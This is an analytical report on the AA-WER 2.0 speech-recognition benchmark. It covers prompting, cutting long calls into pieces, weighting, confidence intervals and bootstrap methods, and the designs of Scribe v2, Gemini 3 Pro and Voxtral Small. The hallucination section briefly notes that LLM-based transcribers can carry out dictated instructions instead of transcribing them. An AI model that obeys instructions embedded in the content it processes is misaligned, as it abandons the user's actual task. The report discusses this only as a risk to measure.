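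It would be natural to expect this to help the models that can take instructions, but the evidence is mixed. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested four commercial models with and without such instructions. The speakers had dysarthria, a speech impairment with neurological causes. The shortest of the three instructions is close to Artificial Analysis's wording, and it had these effects on the error rates:

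| Model | Mild, no instruction | Mild, short instruction | Severe, no instruction | Severe, short instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0.6% | 60.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 1.7% | 66.0% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 3.6% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 3.0% | 65.7% | 66.6% |

The mild cases are a better guide to AA-WER because their error rates are close to those for typical speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with the instruction, going from 2.3% to 3.0%, and the two longer versions didn't help either. But the only two speakers with mild dysarthria said about 1,450 words in total, so the increase amounts to about nine words.

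GPT-4o improved greatly on severe dysarthria because it produced text in the wrong language less often. Without an instruction, it wrote fluent text in the wrong language for 38 of 284 utterances. This became much rarer with the three instructions, which all asked for English. Artificial Analysis's sentence doesn't name a language. Its diarization test sets the language to English where a service allows this, but its description of AA-WER doesn't mention such a setting. The problem should be rare with clear speech.

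The exact wording of the prompt can also matter. *Reducing Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-based Speech Recognition Through Learnable Projection* (2026) compared ten prompts and found that small changes could shift the error rate considerably, and that no prompt was best on every dataset. The researchers trained a separate model with each prompt, so a finished commercial model may be less sensitive to wording. Giving every model the same one-sentence prompt keeps the test simple to repeat, but that prompt may suit some models better than others.

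The sentence also leaves out what a recording is about. A real customer could add the subject or a list of product names, but it is unclear how much this would help. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompts about air traffic control roughly halved Whisper's error rate on that kind of speech. In the study's own test, on oral-history interviews, adding context made no detectable difference to overall accuracy.

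### Cutting up the earnings calls

The clips in AA-AgentTalk and VoxPopuli are short enough for every service, but the earnings calls last 14 to 22 minutes. Artificial Analysis sends each call whole if it can. Otherwise it cuts the call into pieces of about nine minutes or, if those are still too long, about 30 seconds. It cuts at pauses in speech where possible, to avoid splitting a word, then joins the partial transcripts and scores them as one transcript of the whole call.

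In November, Artificial Analysis named seven models that needed this:

| Length of pieces | Models |
|---|---|
| About 9 minutes | GPT-4o Transcribe and GPT-4o Mini Transcribe (OpenAI), Nova 2 Pro (Amazon), Voxtral Mini Transcribe (Mistral) |
| About 30 seconds | Inworld STT 1 (Inworld), Canary-Qwen 2.5B (NVIDIA), Qwen3 ASR Flash (Alibaba) |

None of the five February leaders is on the list, although Gemini 3 Pro was no longer in the ranking by then.

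A 22-minute call becomes three pieces at the longer setting and about 44 at the shorter one. Each cut removes context that could help a model recognize the words on either side. Flynn and Ragni (2026), in *Beyond the Utterance*, measured this effect by training models with ten context lengths, from 10 seconds to an hour, and testing them on four datasets, including Earnings-22. Longer context helped up to about 22 minutes, and in the best case it lowered the error rate by 14.2% compared with 10 seconds.

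If a model got 5% of words wrong on Earnings22, an effect of that size would be 0.7 percentage points on the dataset and less than 0.2 points on AA-WER. Pieces of 30 seconds give more context than Flynn and Ragni's 10-second baseline, so the loss should be smaller. But their method avoided the extra errors next to each cut, and those errors would make the loss larger.

Even when a service receives the whole call, its model may process it in pieces. Whisper, for example, works on at most 30 seconds of audio at a time, so the host has to split longer recordings.

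Long recordings also carry a risk that cutting reduces. A model can get stuck in a repetition loop, where it produces the same phrase over and over and never finishes the transcript. Lee, Kamahori and Kasikci (2026), in *Murmur*, ran two open models on English meetings from the AMI corpus, which averaged about 34 minutes, first whole and then in pieces of up to five and a half minutes. The word error rates were:

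| Model | Microphone | Whole recording | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-ASR | Headset | 30.4% | 23.8% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | Distant | 30.0% | 29.3% |
| MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize | Headset | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize | Distant | 29.2% | 25.3% |

Both models did better when the audio was split into pieces, mainly because a loop then spoiled only one piece instead of the whole transcript. The nine-minute pieces in AA-WER might therefore help a model slightly. With 30-second pieces, the models in the study became much worse at identifying who was speaking but lost less accuracy on the words, which are all that AA-WER measures.

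Because there are only six earnings calls, one bad loop would clearly raise a model's error rate. If the calls were equally long and a model got 5% of words wrong on five of them and 100% on the sixth, its Earnings22 score would be about 21%. The loop would add about four points to its AA-WER. None of the February leaders can have had a failure that large.

Artificial Analysis has also changed its rule for cutting calls into shorter pieces. In June, it cut a call only if the model couldn't handle the whole file. By November, it also cut calls when needed to prevent timeouts or incomplete transcripts. A service that drops the end of a long call can now be run again on shorter pieces, a step customers would have to arrange themselves. The rule doesn't explicitly cover services that return a full-length transcript with a loop in it.

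### Averaging within a dataset

Artificial Analysis calculates a word error rate for each recording and then takes an average weighted by length:

dataset WER = (t₁ × WER₁ + t₂ × WER₂ + …) ÷ (t₁ + t₂ + …)

Here t is the length of each recording. Suppose a 10-second clip has five errors in 25 words (20%) and a 100-second clip has five errors in 250 words (2%). The plain average is 11%. The weighted average is (10 × 20% + 100 × 2%) ÷ 110 = 3.6%, the same as the error rate for both clips combined (ten errors in 275 words). Artificial Analysis weights by length so that many short clips can't outweigh the longer ones.

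The weighted average matches the simple count of errors in this example because both people speak at 150 words a minute. When speeds differ, errors in slow speech count for more. A mistake in a recording at 100 words a minute raises the dataset's score twice as much as one at 200 words a minute, because each word takes up twice as much time. A model that has trouble only with fast talkers therefore does better than it would if Artificial Analysis counted all errors equally, though probably only slightly, since three-quarters of the AA-AgentTalk clips are in the reader's natural style.

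Runaway outputs are a bigger concern. In Alsayegh and Masood's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence. If a model added 4,000 words to one average AA-AgentTalk clip, the clip's error rate would be about 5,000%, raising the dataset's score by about 11 points. Alsayegh and Masood prevented this by capping each utterance's error rate at 100%, which would limit the clip's effect to about 0.2 points.

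Artificial Analysis doesn't mention a cap. The leaders' scores are too low to include a failure like this, but a poor score further down the ranking is harder to interpret. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Flash scored 13.5% in November, and without scores for individual clips, nobody outside Artificial Analysis can tell whether the model is generally inaccurate or failed badly on a few clips.

### Combining the three datasets

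With AA-AgentTalk at 50% and the two public datasets at 25% each, Scribe v2's score is:

0.5 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 4.1 = 0.8 + 0.45 + 1.025 = 2.275

Artificial Analysis reported this as 2.3%. Earnings22 contributes 45% of the total despite its 25% weight, because Scribe v2 made more than twice as many errors per word there as on the other two datasets.

The announcement names the best three models on each dataset as well as the best five overall:

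| Model | AA-AgentTalk | VoxPopuli | Earnings22 | AA-WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not given | 1.7% | not given | 2.9% |
| Voxtral Small | not given | 1.8% | not given | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not given | not given | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5% | not given | not given | 3.2% |
| Universal-3 Pro (AssemblyAI) | 2.3% | not given | not given | not given |
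| Parakeet TDT 0.6B V3 (NVIDIA) | not given | not given | 4.9% | not given |

Scribe v2 leads on AA-AgentTalk and Earnings22, and Gemini 3 Pro leads narrowly on VoxPopuli.

Gemini 3 Pro's missing scores can be worked out almost exactly from the published ones. It was outside the top three on AA-AgentTalk and Earnings22, so it must have scored at least 2.5% and 4.9% there. With exactly those scores, its total would be 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1.7 + 0.25 × 4.9 = 2.9, which matches the published figure. Because the published figures are rounded, its actual scores could be slightly higher, up to about 2.7% on AA-AgentTalk or 5.3% on Earnings22.

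These estimates make it possible to see how much the choice of weights matters:

| Weights | Scribe v2 | Gemini 3 Pro (estimated) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official (50/25/25) | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.6 points |
| Equal for each dataset | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 points |
| By length of audio | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.6 points |
| AA-AgentTalk only | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.9 points |

On the two public datasets alone, Scribe v2 would still lead, with an error rate of 2.95% to Gemini 3 Pro's roughly 3.3%. Artificial Analysis would have had to give VoxPopuli a weight of about 90% to put Gemini 3 Pro first. No other model could overtake Scribe v2 under any weights, because none had a lower error rate on any of the three datasets.

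The rankings below first place depend more on how the datasets are weighted. Universal-3 Pro came second on AA-AgentTalk but isn't among the top five overall, so its word error rate on the public datasets must have averaged about 4% or more. A company that only needs to transcribe requests to a voice agent might reasonably rank it second.

### The lower ranks and The Decoder's figures

The Decoder reported some of the scores further down the February ranking: 4.2% for Whisper Large v3, 5.9% for Qwen3 ASR Flash, 6.0% for Amazon's Nova 2 Omni and 6.1% for Rev AI. Rev AI's error rate was more than two and a half times that of Scribe v2.

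Qwen3 ASR Flash is one of the models that needed audio cut into 30-second pieces in November. Even if Artificial Analysis did the same for it in February, the cuts are unlikely to explain its low place. The cuts would have had to add 6.8 points to its error rate on Earnings22 to account for the 1.7 points between it and Whisper Large v3.

The Decoder and the announcement also give different results for AA-AgentTalk, and this discrepancy matters more than the 0.1-point difference in Gemini 3 Flash's overall score. The Decoder puts Gemini 3 Pro second with 1.7%, just behind Scribe v2's 1.6%, and Universal-3 Pro third with 2.3%. The announcement puts Universal-3 Pro second, also with 2.3%, and Gemini 3 Flash third, with Gemini 3 Pro outside the top three.

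The 1.7% may be a mix-up, since it is also Gemini 3 Pro's score on VoxPopuli. The Decoder took its figures from a post on X, so they may also come from an earlier version of the results. With 1.7% on AA-AgentTalk, Gemini 3 Pro would still reach 2.9% overall if it scored 6.5% on Earnings22, so arithmetic alone can't rule out The Decoder's figures. But the announcement's figures are the ones to use because they come directly from the publisher.

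## Judging whether a lead is larger than chance

Scribe v2's 2.3% is its error rate on one set of about eight hours of audio. If Artificial Analysis had used other readers, speeches and earnings calls, the accents, names and microphones would have been different, and the model's score would have been a little higher or lower. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. A lead no larger than the sampling error means little, because a second test of the same kind could reverse it.

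The usual way to report sampling error is a 95% confidence interval. If someone repeated the test many times with new recordings and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true error rate, meaning its rate on an unlimited supply of similar recordings. Artificial Analysis gives 95% confidence intervals for its diarization test but none for AA-WER.

### A rough margin of error

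The published figures are enough for a back-of-the-envelope estimate, though it is not one that Artificial Analysis has made or checked. It assumes that people speak at 150 words a minute and, less realistically, that each word is an independent chance to make an error. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is then:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

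Here p is the error rate and n is the number of words. For Scribe v2 on AA-AgentTalk, this is √(0.016 × 0.984 ÷ 37,500) = 0.00065, or 0.065 percentage points.

| Dataset | Words (estimated) | Scribe v2's WER | Standard error | Standard error × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | 37,500 | 1.6% | 0.065 points | 0.032 |
| VoxPopuli | 17,900 | 1.8% | 0.099 points | 0.025 |
| Earnings22 | 17,300 | 4.1% | 0.151 points | 0.038 |

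Chance errors on different datasets can partly cancel, so the combined standard error is smaller than the sum of the three numbers in the last column. It is the square root of the sum of their squares: √(0.032² + 0.025² + 0.038²) = 0.056, or about 0.06 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2.2% to 2.4%.

Gemini 3 Pro's standard error, based on its estimated scores on the three datasets, is also about 0.06 points. The difference between the two models has a standard error of √(0.056² + 0.062²) = 0.084 points, so the margin of error is about 0.16 points either way, which is smaller than the 0.6-point lead.

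### Why the true margin is probably wider

Errors aren't independent, because clips from one reader tend to have similar errors, and a bad phone line can cause errors throughout an earnings call. AA-AgentTalk has about 37,500 words but perhaps only 117 voices, so it contains less information than 37,500 independent words would. The 0.06 points from the formula are therefore a lower bound on the uncertainty of Scribe v2's score.

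An old example shows how much this can matter. In 2004, Maximilian Bisani and Hermann Ney described a way to measure sampling error in speech recognition by resampling, and Bisani released a free program for it. The program's web page, RWTH Aachen's *BootLog*, shows results for a system tested on 310 sentences from 20 speakers. The system's error rate was 11.56%, consistent with 855 errors in 7,397 words. The formula for independent words gives a standard error of 0.37 points, while resampling whole sentences gives 0.77 and resampling whole speakers gives 1.81, almost five times the first figure.

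Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, tested what happens when an analyst ignores such groups. They simulated two models with true error rates of 10.0% and 9.5% on 3,000 utterances, and calculated a 95% interval for the difference 1,000 times. When utterances were independent, the interval contained the true difference 94% of the time. When errors were strongly related within groups of 30 utterances, this fell to 41%. Resampling whole groups raised it to 96%.

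AA-AgentTalk has an estimated four clips per reader, so the closest simulation is the one with groups of five. In that simulation, the ordinary interval contained the true value between 77% and 93% of the time, depending on how strongly the errors were related. Related errors are a much bigger problem in Earnings22, where all the errors come from six calls.

One call can decide a ranking. *Earnings-21* (2021), which introduced an earlier collection of earnings calls, reports that every model did much worse than usual on one recording with heavy accents and poor sound. A model built with the ESPNet toolkit came first on the full collection, but the researchers' own Kaldi model would have won without that recording. They reasonably kept it in because real audio includes such recordings, but a test with only six calls may easily contain none or two of them.

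Artificial Analysis could reduce this risk by filling the same 115 minutes with 23 five-minute excerpts from different calls. The full Earnings22 dataset has more than enough calls to choose from. However, the benchmark would then no longer test how well models transcribe long recordings.

### Comparing two models on the same recordings

There is also an effect in the other direction. All the models transcribe the same audio, so a difficult speaker usually raises both scores and changes the gap between them much less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula:

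standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their scores on individual items. If r were 0.5, the standard error of the gap between Scribe v2 and Gemini 3 Pro would fall from 0.084 to 0.06 points. In the BootLog example, the gap between two systems had a standard error of 0.24 points when the program resampled sentences and scored both systems on each sample. It would have been about 1.1 points if the systems had been scored on separate sets of sentences. Those two systems may have been closely related, though, and models from rival companies probably share fewer mistakes.

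This is why checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap can be misleading. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, the interval is 3.2% to 4.7% for Google's tidied setting and 4.3% to 5.9% for Scribe v2 Realtime's. These overlap, but comparing the two directly on the same messages shows a clear difference, at least for that study's one reader. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that a single error bar per model can't, in general, settle every comparison on a leaderboard.

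*Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms* (Gillick and Cox, 1989) proposed two suitable tests. McNemar's test requires independent errors, so it mainly suits systems that recognize isolated words. For connected speech, the paper recommended a matched-pairs test. According to the textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition*, the analyst cuts the transcript into segments at words that both models got right, subtracts one model's errors from the other's in each segment, and checks whether the average difference is far from zero compared with its standard error. The test requires more than about 50 segments. Six earnings calls would supply plenty, but segments from the same call still share a speaker and a phone line, so the test could make the evidence look stronger than it is.

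Resampling whole speakers or recordings, known as the blockwise bootstrap, deals with this. It needs only a table with each recording's length and each model's errors:

1. Put recordings that share a speaker or an event into one group.
2. Draw groups at random until there are as many as in the original test. Each group goes back after it is drawn, so some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Score both models on this sample and subtract one score from the other.
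4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

For AA-WER, the analyst would draw separately from each of the three datasets, combine the results using the official weights, and then subtract. The groups would be readers in AA-AgentTalk, calls in Earnings22, and politicians in VoxPopuli where their names are known. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (Liu and Peng, 2022) gives a method for estimating the groups when they aren't obvious.

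Grouping utterances also made a large difference on real speech in Liu and Peng's earlier study, which compared an improved model with its predecessor. When they resampled whole conversations instead of single utterances, the standard error of the gap between the models was 1.6 times as large on everyday conversations. It was 2.3 times as large on the AMI meetings, where they grouped utterances by speaker and meeting. The improvements were 1.5 points on the conversations and 1.8 on the meetings, so both were still clearly larger than chance.

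### An example with six calls

Suppose that three models transcribe six calls of 3,000 words each. The numbers are invented.

| Call | Model A's errors | Model B's errors | Model C's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 122 | 128 |
| 2 | 90 | 78 | 112 |
| 3 | 130 | 136 | 149 |
| 4 | 120 | 114 | 141 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 117 |
| 6 | 190 | 310 | 213 |
| Total | 740 (4.1%) | 860 (4.8%) | 860 (4.8%) |

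Model A makes 120 fewer errors than each of the other two models, a lead of 0.67 points. But its lead over Model B comes entirely from call 6, since the two are level on the other five calls.

One resample might consist of calls 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Model A then has 640 errors and Model B has 628, so Model B wins. Another might consist of calls 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6, and Model A wins by 252 errors. Over all possible resamples, Model B wins in 15% and the two tie in 4%. The 95% interval for Model A's lead runs from −0.2 to 2.0 points, which includes zero, so the test hasn't shown that Model A is better than Model B.

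The totals for Model C are the same as for Model B, but the lead over Model C is spread evenly over the calls, so it stays between 0.57 and 0.77 points in every possible resample.

Even this interval may be unreliable, because six calls can't represent the full variety of earnings calls, however often they are resampled. Liu and Peng's proof that the method works assumes a large number of groups. A simpler check is to count wins. If each call were a coin toss between two equally good models, one of them would win all six 2 × (½)⁶ = 3.1% of the time. So a model must win all six calls to pass the usual 5% threshold.

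### Which places are distinguishable

Without scores for individual recordings, outsiders can't run the bootstrap on AA-WER. They can instead check which gaps would still be larger than chance if the margins of error were wider than the simple formula suggests. Doubling the margins is reasonable, given that Liu and Peng's factors were 1.6 and 2.3 and that comparing models on the same audio narrows the margins.

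| Comparison | Gap | Margin if errors are independent | Margin if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, first and second | 0.6 points | ±0.16 | ±0.33 |
| Overall, second and third | 0.1 points | ±0.18 | ±0.35 |
| Overall, second and fifth | 0.3 points | ±0.18 | ±0.35 |
| AA-AgentTalk, first and second | 0.7 points | ±0.20 | ±0.40 |
| Earnings22, first and second | 0.3 points | ±0.43 | ±0.85 |
| VoxPopuli, first and second | 0.1 points | ±0.27 | ±0.54 |

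Scribe v2's overall lead is too large to plausibly be chance, unless the true margin of error is more than three and a half times the simple estimate. Most of the lead comes from AA-AgentTalk, which has many more voices than the six earnings calls, so the result doesn't depend on those calls.

The order from second to fifth place is uncertain. Each step is 0.1 points, which is within the margin even under the most favorable assumption, and rounding alone could turn a gap of almost nothing into 0.1. Gemini 3 Pro may well be better than fifth-place Gemini 3 Flash, but a 0.3-point gap is too small to be confident of it. Scribe v2's first place on Earnings22 and Gemini 3 Pro's on VoxPopuli are also uncertain.

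In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) explain that sorting models by a noisy score pushes the lucky ones upward, on private tests as well as public ones. They call this the winner's curse. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks, they estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high, and they put 13 of the 173 models in the top group. Scribe v2's score should have little of this inflation, because no other model was close enough for luck to decide first place.

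Chance could account for much of the order below Scribe v2. The models in second to fifth place span 0.3 points. If those four were equally good and their errors were unrelated, the best and worst would still differ by about 0.13 points on average, or by 0.26 if the errors were twice as large.

A ranking can show such ties by giving each model a range of places. One way to find the range is to compare the models in pairs, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. A model's best possible place is then one more than the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports that, in simulations where some models were equally good, these ranges contained the true places 98% of the time. Ranges found by resampling the recordings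 and noting where each model landed did so only 66% of the time. With the doubled margins, Scribe v2 would be first and the next four would share second place, probably with some of the models just below them.

Resampling the recordings can't measure two other sources of uncertainty. Errors in the reference transcripts could favor one model's style throughout, and a service may return a slightly different transcript each time it receives the same file. For the second problem, Miller recommends running each item several times and averaging the scores. Artificial Analysis doesn't mention doing this for accuracy.

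Artificial Analysis could let others check the ranking by publishing each model's error count for every recording, along with an anonymous speaker number. These data would be enough to run the bootstrap and wouldn't reveal any audio or text from AA-AgentTalk.

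## How the three leading models turn speech into text

Scribe v2, Gemini 3 Pro and Voxtral Small took the first three places in February, but they are different kinds of product. ElevenLabs built Scribe v2 for transcription. Gemini 3 Pro is Google's general model, which also accepts text, images and video. Voxtral Small falls between the two, as a chat model that Mistral trained to transcribe speech and answer questions about it. Only Mistral has published a detailed account of its design, so Voxtral's numbers are the best guide to how such systems work.

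### From sound to words

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, typically 16,000 per second of speech. Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Voxtral*, describe how the model gets from there to a transcript:

1. A program cuts the sound into short frames, 100 a second, and measures the energy of each frame in 128 frequency bands. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of which pitches are loud at which moment.
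2. An encoder turns the spectrogram into vectors, which are lists of numbers describing the sound. It halves the number of frames, to 50 a second, and then adjusts each vector according to the sounds before and after it. The vector for a blurred consonant therefore also carries information from the neighboring vowels.
3. An adapter merges every four vectors into one, which leaves 12.5 a second, and converts them into a form that a language model can use alongside text.
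4. The language model writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, based on the sound vectors and on the text so far.

Thirty seconds of speech start as 3,000 frames and reach the language model as 375 vectors. At 150 words a minute, that is five vectors per word. The adapter lets recordings of up to 40 minutes fit within Voxtral's limit of 32,000 places in the model's input. Without it, a half-hour recording would take up 90,000. Mistral also tried merging eight vectors into one, but the error rate on French rose by more than a percentage point.

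Voxtral's encoder processes audio in 30-second chunks and pads shorter audio to that length. An eight-second clip from AA-AgentTalk gets 22 seconds of padding, while an earnings call passes through the encoder in many chunks. The language model then receives the vectors for the whole call together, so a company name from the first minute can help it recognize a mumbled one in the twentieth.

Some models have no separate language model. Whisper instead produces text with a smaller decoder trained together with its encoder. Cohere (2026) describes its Arabic transcription model as an encoder and decoder with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), less than a tenth of Voxtral Small's size.

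### Why knowledge of language helps

In the VoxPopuli clip where the original transcriber wrote "third counties", the speaker said "third countries". As an invented example, suppose the sound alone favors "counties" by 60 to 40, but the rest of the sentence makes "countries" 50 times as likely. Multiplying the two factors gives 40 × 50 = 2,000 for "countries" and 60 × 1 = 60 for "counties", so "countries" gets a probability of 97%. A model like Voxtral doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but training on speech with its transcripts rewards it for weighing sound and context in much the same way.

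A language model also helps with names, because it has learned from far more text than exists in transcribed recordings. A drug name may appear thousands of times in its training text but hardly ever in its training audio. *Gemini* (2023), the paper on Google's first Gemini models, compares Gemini Pro with USM, the company's dedicated speech model, and finds Gemini Pro better on rare words and proper nouns. The paper illustrates this only with individual examples, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

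The same knowledge can also cause a model to get a name wrong. If a caller's name is Artur, a model trained on text where "Arthur" is much more common may well write that instead.

### Words that nobody said

If a cough completely covers the word in the example above, the sound fits both options equally well. The model then relies on the 50 to 1 odds from the context and writes "countries" whether or not the speaker said it. When a clip has almost no usable speech, the model may write whole sentences this way. Researchers call such invented text a hallucination. One example is the statement about audio files that a model produced when the speaker had said only "Yeah."

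*Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) discusses two likely causes of hallucination. One is poor grounding, meaning the audio has too little influence on the text. The other is a language model's tendency to combine words that often occur together.

Poor grounding alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause hallucination. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) interfered with the internal processing of two speech recognizers that don't contain a large language model. The output became garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was fluent invention. They conclude that hallucination requires a loss of grounding, but that this doesn't fully explain it. Perhaps fluent invention also needs a decoder that is very good at producing fluent text, though this experiment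 didn't test one.

Large language models can also fail in ways that older recognizers rarely do. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unintended translation, repetition that isn't in the audio, missing long passages, and carrying out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it.

Spoken instructions are a particular concern for AA-WER because a fifth of AA-AgentTalk consists of instructions to AI agents. If someone dictates an 80-word request for an email and the model writes a 100-word email instead of transcribing the request, nearly all of the model's words would count as errors. The clip's error rate would be about 125%, which would add 0.27 points to the model's score on AA-AgentTalk. Three or four such clips would account for the entire estimated 0.9-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Scribe v2 on that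 dataset. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the prompt asking for a verbatim transcript should make it rare.

Earlier Gemini models added text in some tests. *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of models that accept audio, tested May 2025 preview versions of Gemini 2.5 on audiobook readings in seven languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash had error rates of 270% in German and 112% in Spanish, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 111% in Italian. Each model's other rates were between 3% and 13%. A few transcripts with a lot of added text probably account for the rates above 100%. When Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same collection of audiobooks, it got only 6.5% of words wrong in German and 4.4% in Spanish. The fault may have been in the preview versions or in how the testers ran them.

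A separate language model that corrects a finished transcript can introduce the same kind of error. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) warns that such a model may add content that was not in the recording, and proposes checking for errors first and verifying each correction afterward.

Invented text is easy to miss because it reads well, so readers are less likely to check it against the recording than they would a garbled phrase.

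### Voxtral Small

Voxtral Small has 24.3 billion parameters, of which 22.9 billion are in the language model, Mistral Small 3.1. The encoder, which Mistral adapted from Whisper Large v3, has 640 million, and the adapter has 52 million. Since Whisper and Voxtral Small share an encoder design, much of Voxtral Small's lead over Whisper on AA-WER probably comes from the language model and Mistral's further training.

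That training had up to three phases. In the first, Mistral cut recordings and their transcripts into short segments and used them for two exercises in equal proportion. In one, the model transcribes a segment of audio. In the other, it receives a segment of audio and writes the text of the *next* segment, which it can do only by following what the speaker is talking about. A marker in the input indicates which exercise to do.

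The researchers also tried each exercise alone. With transcription only, the model transcribed well but could answer almost no spoken questions. With continuation only, it answered questions well but had a word error rate of nearly 60%. The equal mix did about as well on each task as the version specialized for it.

When a recording had no transcript, Mistral used a speech-to-text model to produce one. This provides a lot of cheap training material, but it may pass on that model's mistakes. The paper doesn't give the number of hours of audio or list the training datasets.

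In the second phase, the model learned to summarize, translate and answer questions about recordings. Mistral also added a transcription mode, which users turn on with a marker instead of a written instruction. Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether it used this mode or its usual one-sentence prompt.

The third phase trained the model to give answers that a second model rated highly. For Voxtral Small, the answers improved but the error rate on short English clips rose from 6.31% to 6.50%, so Mistral released the version from before this phase. This shows that making a model more helpful in conversation can make it slightly worse at transcription.

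The paper's English results also give a rough idea of how much a larger language model helps. The averages below cover seven sets of short clips and two sets of earnings calls, which Mistral cut into ten-minute pieces:

| Model | Parameters in the language model | Short clips | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini | 3.6 billion | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe | 3.6 billion | 6.4% | 10.9% |
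| Voxtral Small | 22.9 billion | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 | no separate language model | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not disclosed | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| Scribe v1 | not disclosed | 6.4% | 8.3% |

Voxtral Small's language model is more than six times as large as Voxtral Mini's, while their encoders are the same size. The larger model's error rate was about half a percentage point lower on short clips and slightly higher on earnings calls. A bigger language model helps, but much less than its size might suggest. All these figures come from Mistral's own tests, which used the uncorrected VoxPopuli and Earnings-22 reference transcripts, so small differences may partly reflect transcription style.

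### Gemini 3 Pro and the claim about its training

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can be very large without needing as much computation per token. The model takes in audio directly, without a separate speech-to-text program. Google doesn't disclose the model's size or how its audio encoder works.

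Gemini converts each second of audio into 32 tokens, two and a half times as many as Voxtral, and accepts up to 9.5 hours of audio in a single request, according to Google's *Audio understanding*, a documentation page for the general Gemini models. Google also merges separate audio channels into one. If a call center records the agent and the customer on different channels, merging them discards information that would help when both talk at once. Developers get a transcript by asking for one in the prompt.

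In its article on the February ranking, The Decoder wrote that Google "didn't specifically train for transcription" and that Gemini's results came from its general abilities. It gives no source for this. The announcement from Artificial Analysis doesn't mention Google's training.

Google's papers on earlier models, however, show that it was measuring its general models on transcription and trying to do well. According to *Gemini*, the first generation was trained on the training portion of FLEURS, a public dataset of sentences read aloud in about 100 languages, with transcripts. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists transcription first among the audio tasks that Gemini 1.5 focused on. It also reports an error rate of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro across 53 languages of FLEURS, lower than the 8.2% that Google measured for OpenAI's dedicated transcription model, GPT-4o Transcribe.

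This may not apply to Gemini 3 Pro, because its model card says it is not a modified version of an earlier model. The card lists speech and examples of instructions and responses among the training data, but doesn't mention transcription.

The best support for what The Decoder says is a remark by Google, quoted in *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025), that Gemini 3 Pro models "aren't designed around prioritizing audio understanding". But this remark is about priorities, and a model can be trained extensively on transcription even if audio isn't the main aim of its design.

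Gemini 3 Pro isn't a dedicated transcription model. Google probably still trained it to transcribe speech, given what the company did with the model's predecessors, and there is no published evidence that it didn't.

### Scribe v2

According to Blockchain News' *Scribe v2 Sets New AI Speech Recognition Benchmark* (2026), ElevenLabs announced Scribe v2 on 9 January 2026. AA-WER 2.0 was released less than six weeks later. ElevenLabs' announcement, *Introducing Scribe v2*, presents it as a model for long and complex recordings and recommends the separate Scribe v2 Realtime for voice agents. Scribe v2 nevertheless had its largest lead on the voice-agent prompts in AA-AgentTalk.

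Scribe v2 transcribes speech in more than 90 languages, including recordings that switch between several of them. Customers can supply up to 100 words or phrases, such as product names, and the model uses context to identify where the speaker used them. It can mark and timestamp 56 categories of sensitive or structured information, such as health data and payment details. It also tags sounds such as laughter and footsteps, and labels speakers, up to 32 according to ElevenLabs' *What is Speech to Text?*

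That page also claims 98% accuracy for English and other major languages. If accuracy means 100% minus the word error rate, Scribe v2's AA-WER result of 2.3% gives 97.7%, which is close to the claim. By the same measure, its accuracy was slightly higher than claimed on AA-AgentTalk (98.4%) and lower on the earnings calls (95.9%).

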